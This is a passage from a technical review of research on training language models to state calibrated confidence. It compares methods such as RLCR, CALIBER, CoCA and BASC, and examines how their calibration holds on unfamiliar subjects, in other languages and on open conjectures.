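The other models generally showed the same pattern. On the academic and medical questions, the correlation with consistency was higher than the correlation with accuracy by 0.12 on average, while on arithmetic the correlation with accuracy was higher by 0.27.

Distance from the training data explains the difference. Easy multiplication closely resembles the easy addition and harder multiplication in the training set, whereas ophthalmology is less like surgery or dentistry. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on academic and medical questions, confidence followed consistency there too. They also measured how far each of 38,581 test questions lay from its 100 nearest training questions, using vectors that represent meaning. As the distance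 grew, confidence came closer to consistency and moved further from accuracy (correlation 0.49).

The two abilities also appeared at different times. On academic and medical questions, confidence first followed consistency. With more training, it matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but still followed consistency on held-out topics.

A probe at the end of the network might pick up consistency from the scores the network is about to output. To check this, the researchers retrained everything with the probe halfway through the network. On academic and medical questions, confidence still followed consistency more closely than accuracy, by 0.13. On arithmetic, accuracy's advantage over consistency fell from 0.27 to 0.02. The link with consistency therefore does not come from the output scores, and the learned knowledge of accuracy seems to depend on later layers.

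These results suggest that a model's confidence after calibration training draws on both an existing signal and newly learned information. The existing signal is how firmly the model favours one option before any calibration training, and confidence based on it carries over to new topics. Information about the model's own success rate comes from the training examples and doesn't carry over far beyond similar ones.

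### Errors that the model repeats

If confidence follows consistency, the model stays confident in errors that it makes every time. After training, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence was high on many medical questions that it almost always got wrong. The confidence also never fell below 25%, the rate for guessing among four options, although accuracy often did.

We should expect that floor from a predictor that depends only on how the model spreads its probability across the options. Let qᵢ be the chance that option *i* is correct. Expected accuracy is then Σᵢ qᵢpᵢ, which is at least 1/M as long as the options the model favours are at least as likely to be correct as the others. If the model's probabilities are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and they are calibrated, expected accuracy is 0.94. A prediction below 25% would require some sign that the favoured option is wrong more often than a random pick.

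Asking the model again can also fail to expose such errors. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) sampled three extra answers to each of 100 TriviaQA questions. All three matched the original wrong answer in four of the nine errors one model made, and in two of the eight made by another.

The same experiment suggests that confidence can reflect more than consistency. Without any calibration training, the confidence the models stated with their answers had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, against 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement among samples. However, three samples give only a coarse measure of consistency, and the comparison depends on 17 errors. The models in the ten-model study also had less information, since they had to state their confidence before producing any reasoning or an answer.

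### Training that changes the last step

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained Llama-3-8B to reason, answer and then state its confidence. They used GRPO with the same Brier-based reward as RLCR. Accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%, while ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166.

The reported starting ECE must be wrong or come from a different sample. Mean confidence was 0.869, which is 0.52 above accuracy, and ECE cannot be smaller than that gap. The Brier score is consistent with a gap of that size, since a model with 0.869 confidence on every question would score 0.50. The true improvement in ECE was therefore probably larger than reported.

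A general drop in confidence cannot explain all of the improvement. A model that stated its accuracy, 0.358, as its confidence on every question would be perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score would be 0.230, well above the trained model's 0.166. Training also raised the correlation between stated confidence and the share of sampled answers that were right from 0.18 to 0.52. On questions where the model stated at least 70% confidence, it answered correctly 24% of the time before training and 78% after.

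The results on separate question sets suggest that training also lowered confidence in general. The third column shows the mean confidence after training, derived from the reported averages for right and wrong answers.

| Question set | Accuracy after | Mean confidence after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 14.4% | 0.23 | 0.543 | 0.089 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 28.0% | 0.44 | 0.407 | 0.164 |
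| HotpotQA | 35.6% | 0.38 | 0.459 | 0.085 |
| Natural Questions | 48.2% | 0.50 | 0.367 | 0.033 |
| TriviaQA | 68.4% | 0.48 | 0.242 | 0.211 |

The model's accuracy was 20 points higher on TriviaQA than on Natural Questions, but its stated confidence was slightly lower. Its overconfidence on TriviaQA became underconfidence, and ECE hardly improved. Pooling the datasets hides part of this, because underconfidence on TriviaQA offsets overconfidence on 2WikiMultihopQA.

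Guo and colleagues then compared the model's next-token probabilities before and after training, and found that they had changed mainly at the digits of the confidence and little in the reasoning. They also compared activations at those digits using centred kernel alignment, which equals 1 when two sets of activations have the same geometry. It stayed close to 1 in every layer.

Finally, they decoded the activations of intermediate layers as if each were the last layer. The original model ended up putting most of the probability on high confidence numbers for both right and wrong answers. In the trained model, the late layers shifted probability to low numbers for many wrong answers. The researchers conclude that training improved the step that turns an existing signal into a number.

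For comparison, another copy was trained to write a marker of uncertainty in the middle of its reasoning. Its late-layer activations drifted away from the original model's, unlike those of the copy trained to state its confidence, although the weights of both copies had changed by a similar amount. Learning to write the marker therefore changed the late layers more deeply, while learning to state confidence required only a different mapping to digits.

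Kernel alignment near 1 suggests that the signal existed before training but does not establish it. Kernel alignment compares the overall geometry of the activations, so it could stay near 1 even if training had added a new signal along a few directions. The model could also have learned which questions it fails through a change in how it maps activations to confidence. If the activations already encode a question's topic, training could link some topics to low confidence.

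### An accuracy signal that the model does not express

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, tested whether models' activations predict their accuracy before any calibration training. They gave models questions with no mention of confidence and recorded the activations just before the answer. They then trained a linear probe on these activations to predict how often the model would be right in 50 attempts. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy.

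A second probe predicted the confidence that the model stated when asked only for its confidence. The two probes relied on almost unrelated directions in the activations, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer. Comparing sets of ten directions gave a similar result, with average angles of 76 to 80 degrees, against 79 for random sets. The activations therefore contained information about accuracy, but the model's stated confidence depended little on it.

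When the prompt asked for both a confidence and a solution, the activation directions for high confidence and high accuracy became opposed, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar attribute this to interference from reasoning. But the prompt asked for the confidence first, and they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had started reasoning, so the reasoning itself cannot have caused the effect, though the instruction to solve the problem may matter.

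To correct the stated confidence, they used the probe's output for each question as a target and added just enough of the stated-confidence direction to the activations to make the model state roughly that number. On mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B.

This correction doesn't show that the model could use the accuracy signal by itself. All the information about accuracy comes from a probe trained on marked answers, and the intervention only makes the model write the probe's number. The probe may also have learned which types of problem the model usually fails, which would be new information from the marks. Miao and Ungar showed that the direction for stated confidence works on other question sets, but they report corrected calibration only for mathematics, so it is unclear whether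 the accuracy signal does too.

Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, offer indirect support from training. They found directions in the activations that separate ambiguous sentences from clear rewrites, then penalised changes outside those directions during fine-tuning. This improved calibration more than ordinary fine-tuning did, and more than using the same number of random directions. Existing structure in the model therefore helps calibration training. However, ambiguity is only one source of error, and a model can also answer a clear question wrongly.

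A stronger test would fit a probe to the model before confidence training, using some topics, and compare it with the trained model's confidence on other topics. If training only brings out an existing signal, the two should rank answers about equally well. Researchers could also compare right and wrong answers that the model gives equally consistently. If confidence still ranked the right ones higher on new topics, the model would have a signal of error beyond the inconsistency of its answers.

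### When the evidence changes

We can also test what a model has learned by keeping the question fixed and changing the evidence. A doctor who suspects iron deficiency should adjust their confidence as blood test results come in. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) proves that calibration does not guarantee that a model will do the same.

Take a problem with *m* evidence states, such as a patient's history alone and the history with a blood test. In each state, let *p* be the model's chance of answering correctly and *c* its confidence, and let p̄ and c̄ be their averages over the states. For any two states, let δ be the change in confidence minus the change in *p*. When every problem has the same number of states, the squared error splits into two parts:

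average of (c − p)² = average of (c̄ − p̄)² + average of [Σ δ² / (2m²)]

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of states of a problem. The first part is the error in the problem's average confidence, and the second is the error in how confidence changes with the evidence.

Suppose the model has a 20% chance of a correct diagnosis from the history and 80% once it has the blood test. If every patient is like this one, three sets of confidence compare as follows:

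| Confidence without and with the test | Calibrated? | Error in the average | Error in the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | Yes | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 and 0.9 | No | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | Yes | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, confidence should rise by 0.6 but does not move, so δ² is 0.36 in each direction and the second part is (0.36 + 0.36) / 8 = 0.09. The model is calibrated because half of its answers at 50% confidence are right, but a doctor cannot use its confidence to decide when to order the test. In the second row, the model is miscalibrated, but ordering the test whenever confidence is below 0.6 would work perfectly.

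Calibration doesn't force the first part to zero either. If one patient's average chance is 0.3 and another's is 0.7, a constant confidence of 0.5 is calibrated over the two together but misses each average by 0.2. Senoglu and colleagues penalised something close to the second part with their alignment term, which compared the change in confidence with the change in accuracy when they blacked out an image.

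Li, Shung and Stadie trained models on several versions of each problem, each containing the question and some of the evidence. The model either answers or seeks more information, and its confidence is the probability that it chooses to answer. Their method, SuffiCE, uses cross-entropy to train this confidence to match the share of sampled answers that were right given the same evidence. On MuSiQue, where a question needs three paragraphs, they replaced missing paragraphs with irrelevant ones so that the model could not use the length of the evidence as a cue.

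They also rescaled the untrained model's confidence with Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an offset to its log-odds. This isolates the effect of correcting the level of confidence. The last column shows the correlation between changes in confidence and changes in success.

| Model and questions | Method | Brier | AUROC | Correlation of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, clinical cases (MIMIC) | Untrained | 0.219 | 0.686 | 0.320 |
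| | Rescaled | 0.124 | 0.686 | 0.296 |
| | SuffiCE | 0.105 | 0.844 | 0.474 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, MuSiQue | Untrained | 0.182 | 0.738 | 0.274 |
| | Rescaled | 0.123 | 0.738 | 0.423 |
| | SuffiCE | 0.092 | 0.830 | 0.717 |

For these two models on three question sets, rescaling alone achieves between 33% and 89% of SuffiCE's improvement in the Brier score, but only training improves AUROC. Much of the apparent gain in self-knowledge on the Brier score therefore comes from correcting the level of confidence.

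A model that had only learned which topics it fails on could not distinguish two versions of the same question that differ only in the evidence supplied, so SuffiCE's models must have learned to use the evidence itself. Their confidence may still depend on how consistent their answers are, since a model's answers usually vary less once it has the paragraph it needs. If so, a misleading document that led a model to the same wrong answer every time would raise its confidence.

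## Does the calibration hold on unfamiliar questions?

Most of the gains in the earlier sections are on test questions that resemble the training questions. Users also ask other kinds of questions, and even a proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee calibration on those. It rewards a model for matching its confidence to its success rate on the training questions, which may differ from its success rate on others. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026), an audit of models whose developers trained them for calibration, concludes that rewarding honest probabilities is a property of the objective, not of the trained model, so one still has to measure the model's calibration on new data.

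Suppose a model gets 80% of dosing questions right in training and learns to state a confidence of 0.8 on them. A hospital then uses it on a ward for newborns. The questions resemble those in training, so the model still states 0.8, but it gets only half of them right.

| | Share right | Stated confidence | Gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Newborn ward | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

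The second Brier score is 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.34. Half of the rise, 0.09, comes from the harder questions, since the best single confidence, 0.5, would still score 0.25 on them. The other half is the square of the 0.3 gap between confidence and accuracy.

Some shifts leave calibration intact. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right. Training has equal numbers of each, while the new setting has nine hard questions for every easy one. If the model tells the two apart and states 0.9 and 0.6, it stays calibrated in any mix. If it states 0.75 on everything, it is just as calibrated in training, but in the new setting it is right only 63% of the time. Good ranking therefore protects calibration when only the mix changes, but not on the newborn ward, where questions that look like the training questions have a different success rate.

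New questions can differ in difficulty, subject, language or the quality of the input. If a model's confidence stays the same, it will be overconfident on harder questions and underconfident on easier ones. A new subject can change which cues predict a correct answer. For example, a long question may be hard in mathematics but easy in programming. A new language can lower accuracy even when the content is the same, and typing errors or a blurred photograph remove information the model relied on. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) was an early demonstration that confidence rescaled on familiar data can match accuracy poorly once the data shifts, using image and text classifiers.

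### Improvements outside the training data

RLCR, which adds a Brier penalty to the correctness reward, has some of the most encouraging results. Damani and colleagues reported that it was better calibrated than their baselines on unfamiliar datasets, and researchers at Cohere Labs reran it independently in *CALIBER*. They trained a 7B and a 30B model on 30,000 mathematics problems and tested them on GPQA (198 hard multiple-choice science questions), TriviaQA, and SimpleQA (4,326 short factual questions, of which the models get about 5% right). The last column in each half of the table shows the researchers' own method, also called CALIBER.

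| Model and questions | ECE before | ECE, correctness only | ECE, RLCR | ECE, CALIBER | AUROC before | AUROC, RLCR | AUROC, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 0.208 | 0.211 | 0.092 | 0.028 | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.806 |
| 7B, GPQA | 0.419 | 0.609 | 0.149 | 0.093 | 0.584 | 0.601 | 0.585 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 0.276 | 0.317 | 0.161 | 0.082 | 0.763 | 0.814 | 0.809 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 0.720 | 0.789 | 0.546 | 0.296 | 0.592 | 0.655 | 0.669 |
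| 30B, mathematics | 0.137 | 0.162 | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.609 | 0.807 | 0.797 |
| 30B, GPQA | 0.248 | 0.400 | 0.130 | 0.025 | 0.626 | 0.618 | 0.731 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 0.298 | 0.418 | 0.144 | 0.111 | 0.597 | 0.808 | 0.857 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 0.887 | 0.942 | 0.437 | 0.399 | 0.583 | 0.670 | 0.673 |

RLCR lowered ECE on all three unfamiliar sets, although the model was trained only on mathematics. Training on correctness alone raised ECE on all three. Even after RLCR, ECE was between 0.13 and 0.55 on these sets, compared with 0.03 to 0.09 on mathematics.

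The 30B model's accuracy on GPQA also fell from 54.0% to 42.8% after RLCR, while the model trained only for correctness reached 59.9%. A test on mathematics would not have revealed this loss, because the two trained models scored within a point of each other there.

ConfTuner, which applies the Brier score to the confidence tokens, also lowered average ECE on four question sets outside its training data. CATTO, which adds absolute error to preference training, had an ECE 1.46 to 10.44 points below DPO's on datasets it had not trained on. But even on the datasets it did train on, CATTO's ECE was still 15 to 26 points. Here too, some of the gain over DPO may come from stopping earlier.

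Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, build a method on stopping early. They find that models are best calibrated at an early point in training or fine-tuning, after which accuracy rises a little and ECE climbs. Their method, EUA-Cal, keeps a frozen copy of the early model and adds two terms to cross-entropy. One pulls the model's probabilities towards those of the early copy. The other pulls them towards a second set of probabilities, which depend on how close the early copy's activations for an example lie to the average for each possible answer. For a single training example, the loss is smallest at

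(label + α × early probability + β × activation-based probability) / (1 + α + β)

where the label is 1 for the correct answer. With α = β = 0.2 and both early probabilities at 0.7, this comes to 1.28 / 1.4 = 0.91, whereas cross-entropy alone keeps pushing towards 1. If both early estimates are calibrated, the pull does not distort the overall optimum, because averaging *p* with *p* gives *p*.

They fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and tested it on three other sets. ECE is in points of 0.01.

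| Test questions | ECE, ordinary fine-tuning | ECE, EUA-Cal | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, EUA-Cal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 18.25 | 9.25 | 79.8% | 77.6% |
| SciQ (science) | 6.72 | 2.50 | 92.4% | 92.2% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 25.42 | 12.48 | 72.1% | 73.1% |

EUA-Cal removes between 49% and 63% of the calibration error, depending on the dataset. When Xie and colleagues trained on ARC-Challenge itself, however, the error there fell to 3.60, so training on easy questions and testing on hard ones loses more than a third of the improvement the method could achieve. On SciQ, the error was 2.19 with training on SciQ itself and 2.50 without it, which is hardly any loss. They also trained an image classifier on clean pictures and tested it on noisy, blurred and compressed ones. At every level of damage, EUA-Cal had a lower ECE than most of the other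 methods.

### Better calibrated, but no better at ranking

The method CALIBER has the model state its confidence twice, once before it reasons and once after it answers. If the model solves a problem in six of eight attempts, the target for the first confidence is 0.75 in all eight, because a confidence stated before reasoning can only reflect the model's general chance on the problem. The target for the second is 1 in the six correct attempts and 0 in the other two. The reward combines a squared-error term for each confidence with the rewards for correctness and format. All the results in the table use the second confidence.

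On GPQA, CALIBER cut the 7B model's ECE from 0.419 to 0.093, but AUROC barely changed, from 0.584 to 0.585. The model lowered its confidence by about the right amount but got no better at telling its errors from its correct answers. Its Brier score was 0.246, worse than the 0.236 it would have scored by giving its overall accuracy, 38.2%, as its confidence on every question.

The 30B model did much better on the same questions, with AUROC rising from 0.626 to 0.731. The comparison includes only one model of each size, from different families, so we can't tell whether size was the reason.

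SimpleQA is much harder for the models than the mathematics problems, of which they get nearly 80% or more right. If all the calibration error on SimpleQA is overconfidence, CALIBER lowered the 7B model's average confidence from about 0.77 to about 0.35. That is a big correction, but the model is still seven times as confident as it should be.

Some rival methods rank answers better than CALIBER on unfamiliar questions but calibrate them worse. COREA-lite, a simplified version of an earlier method, trains only the confidence after the answer and uses the share of correct attempts as its target. On TriviaQA with the 7B model, it had a better AUROC than CALIBER (0.840 against 0.809) but a worse ECE (0.121 against 0.082). COREA-lite would suit a hospital that sends the least certain tenth of answers to a doctor, but a hospital that shows the confidence numbers to patients would do better with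 CALIBER, or with COREA-lite's numbers corrected on the hospital's own data.

*CALIBER* suggests that asking for confidence before reasoning helps because the model judges the problem from the prompt alone, not from one particular attempt at it. Nobody has tested this directly. On the unfamiliar sets, the 7B model's confidence rose after reasoning by an average of 5.0 points when its answer was right and fell by an average of 3.6 when it was wrong. The confidence that users see is therefore mostly set before the reasoning starts.

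### Probes and assessors in a new subject

The section on scoring rules described a small probe, trained on a model's activations, that calibrated confidence about as well as reinforcement learning did. In *Confidence Before Answering*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds on other subjects by training every method on mathematics, then testing it on programming tasks and factual questions.

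Their method, CoCA, has the model state its confidence before it answers. The target for that confidence is the share of the model's sampled answers to the question that are correct. Separate rewards train the confidence and the answer. They compared CoCA with a probe on frozen activations and with an assessor, a second language model that reads only the question and predicts whether the first will answer it correctly. The table gives ECE.

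| Model | Source of confidence | Mathematics | Code | Factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Stated, untrained | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| | Probe | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| | Assessor | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| | CoCA | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Stated, untrained | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| | Probe | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| | Assessor | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| | CoCA | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
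| Qwen2.5-7B | Stated, untrained | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| | Probe | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| | Assessor | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| | CoCA | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.26 |

On code, the probe and the assessor lost their gains for the two larger models. The 7B model's probe was far worse than the untrained confidence, with an ECE of 0.71. Because the model solved 77% of the tasks, an ECE that high means the probe was hugely underconfident. An average confidence of about 0.06 would produce that ECE, and a constant confidence of 0.06 would also produce the reported Brier score of 0.68. A user who relied on this probe would discard nearly every working program. The cause may be that activations for code are unlike anything in the probe's training data, in which case its output on code is arbitrary.

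The results favor CoCA less clearly on factual questions. The probe and the assessor both still did much better than the untrained confidence, and the probe beat CoCA with the 7B model. On code, CoCA barely helped the 3B model, reducing ECE from 0.30 to 0.28. Only the smallest model kept its low error in all three subjects.

Ranking also weakens in a new subject. In a separate comparison with shorter training, RLCR's AUROC on the 7B model was 0.85 in mathematics but 0.67 on both code and factual questions. CoCA's was only 0.73 in mathematics but stayed close to that in the other subjects, at 0.74 on code and 0.70 on factual questions.

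#### A familiar test can favour the wrong method

A developer who compares methods only on questions like the training data may pick one that fails on other questions. Li and colleagues trained a version of CoCA with a single reward for the whole response instead of separate ones. The single reward gave a lower ECE than separate rewards in mathematics (0.09 against 0.12) but a higher ECE on code (0.23 against 0.15). Its AUROC on code was 0.52, close to guessing, while separate rewards reached 0.74.

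An ablation in *CALIBER* shows the same pattern. It swapped the two targets, training the first confidence on single answers and the second on the share of correct attempts. With the swap, the 7B model's ECE was slightly better in mathematics (0.024 against 0.028) but much worse on SimpleQA (0.529 against 0.296). The 30B model also did worse on unfamiliar questions with the targets swapped, but the length of its first training stage differed too, so the swap may not be the only cause.

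The researchers also used the mathematics test questions to choose which checkpoint of each model to keep, which makes the results on familiar questions look slightly better than they should. They did not use the other three sets to make this choice.

### Other languages and damaged inputs

On questions unlike its training data, a model's confidence tracks how consistently it gives the same answer, as the previous section showed. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) train a calibrator directly on this consistency. The calibrator is separate from the model and can be trained without knowing the correct answers.

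BASC has the model answer each calibration question twice, independently, and scores the pair 1 if the answers agree and 0 if they don't. One pair is a very noisy measure of consistency, but the average over many questions with similar activations is close to the chance that the model would repeat its answer. BASC trains a regression to predict agreement from the activations, then uses held-out questions to fit a step function that adjusts the regression's score and never falls as that score rises. In use, the model answers only once. BASC can also skip the regression and adjust the model's token probability instead.

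The researchers tested it on mathematics in eight languages, calibrating on one group of languages and testing on another. They also calibrated on one dataset and tested on another, within mathematics and within question answering. The table gives ECE averaged over the models and shifts.

| Source of confidence | New languages | New mathematics set | New question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, unadjusted | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
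| Stated confidence, untrained | 0.175 | 0.135 | 0.398 |
| BASC on token probability | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| BASC on activations | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| Agreement with 100 fresh answers | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |

When the calibration and test questions came from the same mathematics set, both versions of BASC had an ECE of about 0.045. When they came from different sets, the ECE doubled for the version that uses activations and tripled for the version that adjusts token probability. The adjusted probabilities were then less well calibrated than the unadjusted ones. Temperature scaling carries the same risk, because it also assumes that a given score corresponds to the same chance of being correct on both sets.

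Fresh sampling involves no fitting, so the shift hardly affects it. Its error on question answering is 0.141 with the shift and nearly the same without it. This error comes from wrong answers that the model repeats.

Changing the language did less harm here than changing the question set, but all eight languages are widely used. Brom tested Jev, a commercial decision model, in 51 locales besides English. A decision model picks from a list of options the caller supplies and gives each a probability. Brom used English to choose a confidence threshold above which at least 95% of Jev's decisions should be right. Decisions above that threshold were at least 95% accurate in only 8 of the 51 locales.

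*Zuse* (Imam, 2026) reports nearly the opposite for a family of decision models built for 27 European languages. When the largest model answered the same reading and topic questions translated into 26 of those languages, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.015 across languages. Chance alone would produce about 0.014.

The two results are compatible because Zuse's developer trained it for those languages, while Jev's documentation names English as its primary training language. Brom's test is also stricter, since accuracy above a threshold can fall from 96% to 94% and miss the promised level while ECE barely changes. Zuse also scores 23 to 28 points lower in languages that its base model's documentation doesn't list.

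Damaged text has a similar effect. Brom found that a guarantee set on clean text no longer holds when the text contains ordinary typing errors. Training on text with errors raised accuracy on such text without lowering it on clean text, though those runs were exploratory.

### What an overall figure hides

An overall ECE can be low because overconfidence on some tasks cancels underconfidence on others, as it did for Zuse. The largest model's ECE was 0.016 over all 20,044 questions from 11 sources, but it averaged 0.035 when measured within each source, ranging from 0.007 to 0.091. The model was overconfident on a Norwegian quiz and on academic subjects, and underconfident when judging whether sentences were grammatical. The two smaller models erred in the same directions.

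No single temperature can correct a model that is overconfident on some sources and underconfident on others. Fitting one temperature per source would give values from about 0.25 to 2.5. With two options, a temperature of 0.25 raises a confidence of 0.8 to 0.996, while a temperature of 2.5 lowers it to 0.64.

Imam developed Zuse and used the same test suite to help choose the model and to evaluate it, so the overall figure is probably too favorable. Most results come from a single training run, and the training data is secret, so outsiders can't judge how unfamiliar the tasks were. On a test of when to call a software tool, scored after development ended, the model was right 57.5% of the time with an average confidence of 72.9%.

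Brom's October 2026 audit includes an even wider spread. Laya is an open decision model whose code combines cross-entropy with rewards from proper scoring rules. Its multilingual version had an ECE of 0.110 on 1,000 short user requests in Portuguese, and temperature scaling reduced this to 0.045. The rescaled model's ECE was 0.312 on requests about dates and times, compared with a median of 0.142 across request types.

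Some of that spread comes from small groups, which inflate ECE because one or two lucky answers can pull a bin's accuracy away from its confidence. Some of the audit's groups may have as few as 30 requests. By a rough calculation using the audit's 15 bins, a perfectly calibrated model whose confidence is spread evenly between 0.25 and 1 would show an ECE of about 0.04 on 1,000 answers, 0.15 on 50 and 0.2 on 30. The median of 0.142 could therefore be mostly noise. The 0.312 for dates and times is harder to explain as noise, but it probably overstates the true error because it is the worst of many groups.

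The other models in the audit were more evenly calibrated across request types. Jev had an ECE of 0.020 overall and 0.077 on its worst type. Laya had an ECE of 0.012 overall and 0.083 on its worst type after fine-tuning on 11,274 Portuguese requests.

### Forecasts on open conjectures

Open mathematical conjectures are among the most unfamiliar questions, since no training set can contain their answers. In the November 2026 study by Khaitan and colleagues, described in the first section, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra gave 87 conjectures an average chance of 61.7% and settled 10.3% of them. Its estimates had an AUROC of 0.714.

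Leaving conjectures the model had given less than a 50% chance off the list doesn't explain the gap, because a calibrated model would still settle 60% of the conjectures it rated at 60%.

OpenAI has not disclosed whether or how it trained the model's confidence, so the result is not evidence for or against any method in the earlier sections. It does show that a leading model can be overconfident by 50 points on questions very unlike any it could have been trained on.

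### What helps, and what it takes

Broader training data is the obvious remedy, since a scoring rule can match confidence to success only on questions that training includes. But broader data requires a way to mark answers in each new subject. CoCA and CALIBER train on mathematics because a program can check a numerical answer. Summaries, advice and conversation have no such check, so Li and colleagues suggest using human preferences or graders with a written standard instead. A model trained on a grader's marks learns how often the grader will approve its answers, which matches how often they are right only if the grader marks them correctly.

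There is still little evidence that training on a wider range of subjects helps. Li and colleagues also trained a model on code instead of mathematics and saw broadly similar gains. This shows that the method works in another subject, but not that training on both subjects is better than training on one. A proper test would keep the number of training questions fixed, spread them over one, three or ten subjects, and measure ECE and AUROC on subjects left out of all the training sets.

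Labelled samples from the new setting are more dependable, and the number needed can be modest. Brom calculates that it takes at least 58 labelled decisions above a fixed threshold, all correct, to show with 95% credibility that such decisions are at least 95% accurate. With one error, the minimum rises to 92. Showing at least 99% accuracy takes 298 decisions with no errors. If only 40% of decisions pass the threshold, a hospital would need to label about 145 cases to get 58 above it.

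The lowest threshold that reached 95% in the sample may fall short on new questions. Thresholds chosen this way for various targets missed them in 147 of Brom's 190 evaluations, because a threshold often reaches its target in the sample by chance. Imam had the same problem with Zuse, where a threshold set for 5% errors on one half of an English test gave 8.9% on the other.

The labels also have to come from the current mix of questions. Brom tested the fine-tuned Laya by leaving the request blank and offering five similar options. Depending on the version, Laya still chose the correct option 44% or 37% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, because it had learned how often each kind of request occurs. That is useful until the frequencies change, and then someone has to collect new labels.

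In some settings, labels take a very long time to collect. Attempting the 87 conjectures took around three weeks and gave an estimated success rate for the model of 10%, give or take about 6 points.

Without labels, unlabelled questions from the new setting still provide part of the benefit. Zollo and colleagues used 400 questions with two responses each. Averaged over 36 combinations of model and dataset, BASC had an ECE of 0.083, compared with 0.197 for the raw token probability and 0.051 for the same procedure with correct answers as labels. Labels made the most difference in question answering, where ECE was 0.119 without them and 0.064 with them.

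Checking calibration by subgroup requires naming the groups in advance and labeling enough answers in each. If a model is right about 80% of the time, measuring its accuracy in one group to within 5 points takes roughly 250 answers, and ten groups take 2,500. Sixty answers per group would be enough to catch an error of 10 points or more. In groups that small, average confidence minus accuracy is a safer measure than ECE because it has no upward bias, although overconfidence at one level can cancel underconfidence at another. With 20 groups, about one will fall outside its 95% margin by chance, so a group that looks miscalibrated needs a second sample before anyone corrects its confidence.
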